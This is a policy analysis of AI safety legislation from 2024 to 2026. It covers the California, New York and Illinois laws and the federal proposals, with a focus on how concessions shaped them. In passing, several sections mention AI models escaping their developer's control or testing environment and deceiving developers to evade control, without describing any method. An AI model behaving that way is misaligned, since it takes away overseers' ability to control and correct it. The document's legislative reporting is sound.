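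Astral Codex Ten doesn't believe Newsom's stated reasons. Citing anonymous supporters of the bill, it blames his wealthy allies in the technology industry, including Ron Conway, an investor who had donated $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election. Nobody has shown that donors decided the matter, but under either explanation Wiener had conceded to the wrong people. If donors did decide it, the amendments had to satisfy investors like Conway, and Casado's reaction suggests they didn't. If Newsom meant what he wrote, the amendments had to address the bill's scope and evidence.

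Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favored the bill 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together.

### SB 53 starts lower

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating powerful AI models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047.

Wiener meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing center. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. The experts published their report in June 2025, recommending more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. In July Wiener added duties based on their advice. Legislators had cut back many of those duties by the time Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

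| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety plan | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
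| Time to report most incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Who can update the scope | A state agency | The attorney general | Only the legislature |

SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of a model's training cost. It covered newly trained models that cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for one of them would have been over $10 million. SB 53's limit is $1 million, which San Francisco Public Press calculated comes to $20,000 a life if a model kills 50 people.

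The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made since July. Wiener removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on these models. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, though they still had to send confidential summaries to the state. San Francisco Public Press found that companies also no longer had to report the theft of a model's core code unless somebody was hurt or killed, and by then a thief may already have removed the model's safeguards. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that made a risk "catastrophic" from 100 to 50.

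Some of these were requests that Wiener had turned down the year before. In 2024 Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, no whistleblower duties for contractors and no identity checks on cloud customers. SB 53 met all three requests.

Anthropic warned in 2024 that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 requires large companies to follow their own safety plans, and the state can fine them if they don't. But it sets no minimum for what a plan must achieve and leaves out the liability provisions of SB 1047.

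### Who changed position in 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without its earlier reservations. It told the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous bill, and that it would keep competitors from cutting back on safety. Anthropic already published a safety plan and detailed reports on its models, so the law required little more of it but would bind its rivals. This fits well with Meckling's explanation of why companies support regulation.

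The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, moved from opposing SB 1047 to opposing SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They thanked him for the September changes but asked for more. They called the $1 million maximum fine, which had just been cut by 90 percent, excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and they wanted 60 days to fix violations. They also objected to the confidential summaries that had replaced public disclosure of internal risks. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, remained opposed.

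OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53. San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state law if they followed federal or international frameworks. The company got part of what it wanted, since state officials can accept a federal standard if it is at least as strict as SB 53. Google took no public position, while Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* describes Meta and OpenAI as "seemingly making peace" with the state. If that is right, the milder text helped reduce opposition from two important companies, at least in California.

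Softening had less effect on legislators. The Assembly passed the final bill 57 to 7, but the Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Since the veto, the bill had become weaker, the experts had reported, and the governor's office had taken part in the negotiations. Two bills aren't enough to measure the effect of each change, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

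The expert report can't explain all of the weakening. It led Wiener to add disclosure and incident reporting to SB 53 in July, which made the bill stronger. In September he went against some of its advice by removing the audits, although the expert group had emphasized independent evaluation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also describes late amendments that narrowed who could get whistleblower protection.

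Newsom's objection to SB 1047's scope can't explain why he signed SB 53 either. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its strongest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The experts had cautioned against using company size this way because a small company could build a dangerous model. Trade groups raised the point against SB 53, and Newsom signed it anyway. He either changed his mind about scope or had cared about it less than his veto message suggested.

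The report probably also helped because Newsom had commissioned it, so he could sign a bill based on it without appearing to reverse himself. Anthropic and the trade groups both cited it in their letters, and by September they were arguing over how closely SB 53 followed it. That was an easier argument for Wiener than whether California should regulate these models at all.

The clearest difference from 2024 is the involvement of the California governor's office. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the September changes came out of talks involving the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups and academics. In Connecticut, too, the bill that became law was the one whose sponsor had reached a deal with the governor.

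These talks suggest the September cuts were a trade with Newsom, but Wiener's staff wouldn't explain who had asked for each change or why, so it is impossible to tell which cuts secured his signature. Newsom might have refused to sign a bill with audits starting in 2030. Or he might have had no strong view on the audits, and Wiener might have dropped them to appease the trade groups, which still opposed the bill.

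Wiener made his largest concession much earlier, when he left SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models out of SB 53 from the start, before Newsom had promised anything. That was a preemptive concession, although he at least knew from the veto that SB 1047 was unacceptable. In 2024, Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 quoted by Astral Codex Ten, had similarly advised supporters to split the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency or whistleblower protection. He predicted that a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

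### New York negotiates after passing a stronger bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. Unlike SB 53, it barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required companies to report incidents that increased that risk, even if nobody had been hurt.

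New York governors often agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterward, and Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with language from SB 53. The sponsors resisted and won back some of the original text. Hochul did not sign the bill until December.

| | RAISE Act, as passed | After the deal with Hochul | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
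| Time to report most incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| New oversight office | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services | No |

Bores and Gounardes traded their concessions to Hochul for her signature, and only after both chambers had passed a strong bill. They also did a little better than Wiener. New York kept the shorter deadline, allows higher fines for repeat violations, and gained an office whose staff can watch the industry full time.

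The difference is small considering how much stronger the New York sponsors' bill had been. Hochul could veto it and leave the state with no law of this kind, so the sponsors had little leverage. She could also argue for matching California's law, which was already in place and which companies would have to comply with anyway. If Wiener had kept the audits or the larger fines, Hochul's opening proposal might have included them.

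### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. He was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. The group's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Greek news site hashmag.gr (2026) reports that the group has $100 million and that the RAISE Act had angered it.

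The weaker law didn't stop the campaign to defeat Bores. On the morning of the primary, June 23, 2026, The New Republic published *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), about the money still being spent against him. Hashmag.gr describes the race as a $27 million proxy war, but that total probably includes money spent to help Bores, since a group funded by Anthropic supported him.

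Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reports. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson. Strauss (2026) notes that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stayed out of the contest. Because many other factors could have affected the race, the result doesn't show that the attacks decided it.

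The campaign against Bores is still useful evidence about what concessions can achieve. Hochul, not Leading the Future, had demanded the changes to the RAISE Act, and the group had never promised to leave Bores alone in return. By 2026 it also had other reasons to oppose him, which softening a state law did not remove. In Congress he could have helped write national rules, and his defeat might discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. Concessions will probably do little to protect a sponsor's career, especially if she plans to run for higher office on her record of regulating the industry.

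### Illinois puts the audits back

Illinois passed the next major law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that legislators modeled it on the California and New York laws. According to WGLT, a public radio station, the act newly requires large developers to report the risks their models pose.

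SB 315 also requires the independent audits that Wiener had removed from SB 53. Every year, an auditor must examine the safety practices of companies that develop the most powerful models. California's audits wouldn't have started until 2030. According to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, SB 315 passed with broad support. Illinois decided to require audits only ten months after California decided to drop them.

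### Did the milder bills help or hurt?

The case for softening is that California went from a veto to a law in one year. Nolan (2025) describes that law as a significant step because it makes companies disclose how they plan to prevent catastrophes and protects some employees who report dangers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which cosponsored SB 53, calls it "evidence-generating policy" that can help legislators write better rules later. The law supports this modestly by requiring state officials, from 2027, to publish a yearly summary of safety incidents and recommend whether to change which companies it covers. Illinois later built on the California and New York laws, as people who favor starting with a weak law would hope.

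The opposing case is that SB 53 gave other governors a weak standard to cite. New York is the best example, because its legislature had already passed a stronger bill and Hochul used California's text to weaken it. After the veto of SB 1047, some of its supporters warned that the industry had rejected the best deal it would ever get and that the next bill would be harsher. California's next bill was milder, so the companies that fought SB 1047 had little reason to regret it.

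Both effects seem real, but they apply to different parts of the laws. California and then New York dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, and both states cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. California also dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois later adopted one. California's weak law didn't prevent a stricter one in Illinois, partly because Illinois legislators needed only their own governor's agreement.

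It is less clear that SB 53 made the Illinois law possible. AI systems became much more capable between September 2025 and July 2026, and Illinois legislators might have acted without SB 53 as an example. Pritzker gave another reason at the signing, saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Some federal proposals would override state laws like his, removing both the stricter Illinois rules and the weaker California ones.

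## What have concessions bought in Congress's AI negotiations of 2026?

When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, two members of Congress, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, were already working on a federal bill that could cancel it. They had released a draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. Over the next six months, they and other legislators produced several competing plans for a federal AI safety law. The main concession on offer was an override of state laws.

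### A narrower override with no end date

The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, after which the ban would expire unless Congress renewed it. Industry still opposed the draft, as did civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data.

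Safety advocates liked much of the draft but not the override. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in an article carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged that the override made it harmful on balance. The draft was stricter than state law in at least one respect. FPF notes that its definition of a "critical safety incident" didn't require actual harm, though it left out a model deceiving its developer to evade control.

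On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. It required the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional suspension order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

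The new override covered only state rules on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States kept their authority over matters such as child safety, privacy and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because of its override. It endorsed the bill because the narrower override answered its central concern, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

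Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," in a comment collected in Representative Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 1047, also praised the revision, though he saw important issues left to fix. The sponsors won these groups over by taking back part of a concession, so the episode is evidence that strengthening a bill can win support, at least when its natural supporters are unhappy.

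But the sponsors also dropped the override's three-year limit. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, its president, Brad Carson, objected that the override would now constrain states permanently. Supporters of state rules would have had to pass a new law to end it, whereas the override in the June draft would have expired unless Congress voted to keep it.

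Carson also pointed out that the override would take effect immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies could have escaped state audits without yet facing federal ones. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supported the bill overall, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Carson's other complaints were that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and left the first decision about releasing a risky model to the developer.

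### What the override gained and what it cost

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill with the override. The bill looks like a trade in which Trahan got audits and an emergency power to suspend models, and Obernolte got a single national standard. But neither has published the terms, and Trahan may have wanted that standard anyway. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), she presented it as a way to protect the public without slowing innovation.

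Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, made the usual argument for compromise in the same press release, calling the bill imperfect but saying the country needed something "that can actually pass this Congress." To become law, the bill would also have needed votes from Senate Republicans and President Trump's signature. The override was a preemptive concession to them, since they had made no known promise in return.

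The override did help with one powerful Republican. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill in October. His support mattered more than an additional cosponsor's because his committee was one of the two that had received the bill.

The concession hurt the bill among Democrats. Hashim and Irwin report that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because of its override, and that party leaders were annoyed with Trahan for bypassing them. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs both said they disliked the bill because of the override, and began promoting their own. Trahan had found Republican partners before she had her own party's support, much as Lautenberg did with the chemicals bill in 2013.

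Trahan later dropped the override from her revised bill, which for now has no Republican sponsor. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he and Trahan are still talking. The benefits of dropping the override are less clear, since Beyer and Jacobs, who disliked it, still put forward their own, stricter bill.

### The Senate tries a larger bargain

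Meanwhile, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were working on a different bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. On July 30, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

The three never published a text, but Reuters learned the main terms from Senate aides and others, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed them on September 14. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

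This would have been a bigger exchange than the one in the July FRONTIER Act. A duty of care applies to what a company does, so it goes further than SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan and follow it. States would have lost some authority, but the federal government could have enforced a duty of care, which California had dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

The negotiators also protected themselves better by keeping their text private. Klobuchar could discuss an override with Thune and Cruz while making it depend on the final deal, whereas Trahan had put hers in a bill that anyone could quote back to her. Some risk remained, since Reuters reported the private terms within weeks, but an offer reported in the press is easier to withdraw than one written into a public bill.

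By September 29 the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." The committee would not act before the election, which left only the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Several disagreements had been building:

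- The negotiators disagreed about who should run safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.
- They hadn't settled how much power the government should have to block a model. That summer, disagreements with Anthropic had already put a nearly finished deal on hold, according to sources cited by Punchbowl and relayed by the news service Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to stop them.
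- Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not one of the three negotiators. She raised concerns publicly in early September, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.
- Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The public reporting doesn't establish which of these mattered most. Time was also short. Semafor's sources had called the bill the only realistic chance for AI safety legislation before the midterms, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone.

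It is also unclear whether a weaker bill would have passed. Reducing the government's power to block models might have satisfied Anthropic, but it would probably have made Cantwell and Klobuchar less willing to accept an override.

### Advocates publish their minimum terms

On September 16, while the senators were still negotiating, 20 organizations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, which ARI (2026) published. The signatories included Encode, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June. They named three terms as the minimum they would expect from a federal law:

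1. The government, rather than AI companies, sets binding and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.
3. Federal law sets a floor, and states remain free to add stricter rules.

The letter was blunt about overrides: "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Public Knowledge signed it too, although the group had endorsed the July FRONTIER Act, which had a narrower override. The two positions are compatible, because a group can back the best bill available in the House and ask the Senate for a better one. But the signature suggests that sponsors can't rely on an endorsement to limit what a group asks for next.

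The signatories told senators what they wanted before anyone had published a text, which is the opposite of conceding preemptively. This helps in bargaining because a negotiator such as Klobuchar can point to the letter when she refuses to give way, and because the groups would find it embarrassing to accept much less. But the groups didn't say they would oppose a bill that fell short, so the letter was a weaker commitment than a president's promise to veto such a bill.

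The letter probably didn't cause the standstill. The negotiators' disagreements were already public, and on the day the groups sent the letter, Everett and Gold described the window as nearly shut.

### What Anthropic proposed

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft required outside evaluators to assess models and companies' practices for catastrophic risk, and it overrode state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in other ways.

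The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority and had to petition a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the model had to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

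The court would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

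Companies could also challenge a blocking decision in court under the Senate outline, but they would have to sue after the government had already blocked the model. Under Anthropic's version, the government would have to go to court first, and the company could presumably keep the model in use until the government won, which matters a great deal if the danger is imminent.

The draft also barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model, and it barred state legislatures and courts from suspending one on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin said the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting such models. If he is right, the draft was worse than existing law on that point, though it would have added audits and incident reports that federal law lacks.

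Evaluators could certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available." The Commerce Department could not have fixed this by setting standards for evaluators, nor could it have defined what counts as a safe model. Since states would also have lost much of their authority, tightening the rules would have required another act of Congress, as it did for cigarette warnings after 1965.

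The draft improved on the July FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of the draft, says it has good provisions on how AI companies protect their systems. The draft also addressed models escaping containment and the risks of automating AI research. Subramanyam had been trying to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act since August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

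Anthropic responded to the criticism within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the override wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim criticizes the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a capricious administration had targeted. But that concern is also the best argument for the court test, because a government that can block a model without persuading a judge could use that power against a company it dislikes. It does much less to justify self-certified evaluators or the ban on later standards.

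### Can a friendly company lower the starting point?

Legislators might give Anthropic's draft more weight than one from a company that usually fights regulation. Because Anthropic endorsed SB 53, they could mistake the draft's terms for what safety advocates want. They could also treat the draft as the strictest bill that industry would tolerate. Either way, a senator who proposed something stronger would look more demanding than she would have before the draft was released.

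Anthropic's earlier requests have had lasting effects. In California, Wiener turned down three of them in 2024, but all three were in the law he passed the next year. In the Senate, the company's reported objection to the Commerce Department's power held up a deal in the summer, and by October that objection had become legislative text in the form of the court test. Anthropic's draft limited when the government could step in by using thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which mirror the figures California's AI laws use to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for.

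There is little sign so far that Anthropic's draft lowered anyone's opening offer. The bills legislators later proposed were stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which had set a public benchmark in July. The leak probably helped, because it let critics attack the draft before any legislator had adopted it and compare it with the FRONTIER Act. If Congress had seen Anthropic's draft first, the FRONTIER Act might have looked ambitious by comparison.

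But a few weeks is a short test, and the new bills came mostly from Democrats who already wanted more than Anthropic was offering. The draft could still become the starting point for Republicans who want an override and need a bill that a leading AI company will support.

### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

By December 4 there were three serious federal bills on advanced AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. They were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Beyer, Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

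| Proposal | State laws | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overridden on three subjects, permanently | Independent auditors | Emergency orders, for a limited but renewable period |
| Senate talks, September | Overridden | In dispute | Block its release, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic draft, October | Overridden on similar subjects, with no state power to suspend models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Persuade a federal court |
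| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger laws kept | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws kept | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Stronger laws kept | Government evaluators inside companies | Block models judged unacceptably dangerous |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't meet the first of the advocates' minimum terms. The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all of them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

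The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Representative Maloy, even though it contains no override. That weakens policy analyst Adam Thierer's October claim that no national framework is possible without one. But Maloy is one House member supporting a discussion draft, while the July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and some support from a committee chair.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. The sponsors may have chosen the delay because a new regulator takes time to hire staff and write standards, in which case it isn't a concession. The delay would do less damage than the gap in the July bill, because state laws would remain in force and the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt models.

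### Incidents, the election and the veto

Hashim and colleagues call the absence of an override "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Bargaining tactics can explain only part of that shift, and the order of events helps separate them from the other causes.

More capable AI systems had changed the debate before anyone offered a concession. Bullock traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks, and Trump administration officials began to talk differently about AI risks. Criticism of the June draft explains why Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in July better than an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment does. They had spent seven weeks revising the text, and the escape came only in the week they introduced the bill.

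The later changes are harder to attribute to any one cause. Incidents continued through the summer, and the advocates cited them in their letter. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* repeats a claim from Semafor's sources that the Senate bill was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. His resignation may have added urgency, but it can't have started the effort, because he resigned in September and Klobuchar had announced the bill in July.

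The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. They had been preparing for this, and several already opposed an override. Beyer and Jacobs criticized the FRONTIER Act's version around the start of October, and the same month Cantwell published a framework that didn't mention an override. The election gave Democrats less reason to accept Republican terms during the lame-duck session. Trahan would have had reason to drop the override even if it had been a sensible offer in July, because the people she most needed to please had changed.

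In the terms of Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, the election changed who writes the next bill, but Trump is still a pivotal actor because he can veto it. Democrats will also need Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate.

It is hard to say what Trump would sign. His June executive order on AI and cybersecurity expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Yet Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what his administration already does. His AI task force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. He may therefore accept audits he would have resisted a year ago, for reasons that have little to do with sponsors' concessions.

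If Trump and Senate Republicans want to get rid of the state laws, an override is still the most valuable thing Democrats can offer them. Democrats left it out of their December bills, so they can still trade it for a signature or for Senate votes. The July FRONTIER Act had included it without a promise of either. No public evidence shows that Trahan dropped it to preserve it for a trade, and she may just have been responding to her own party. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, so the sponsors will have to decide again whether to start with an override.
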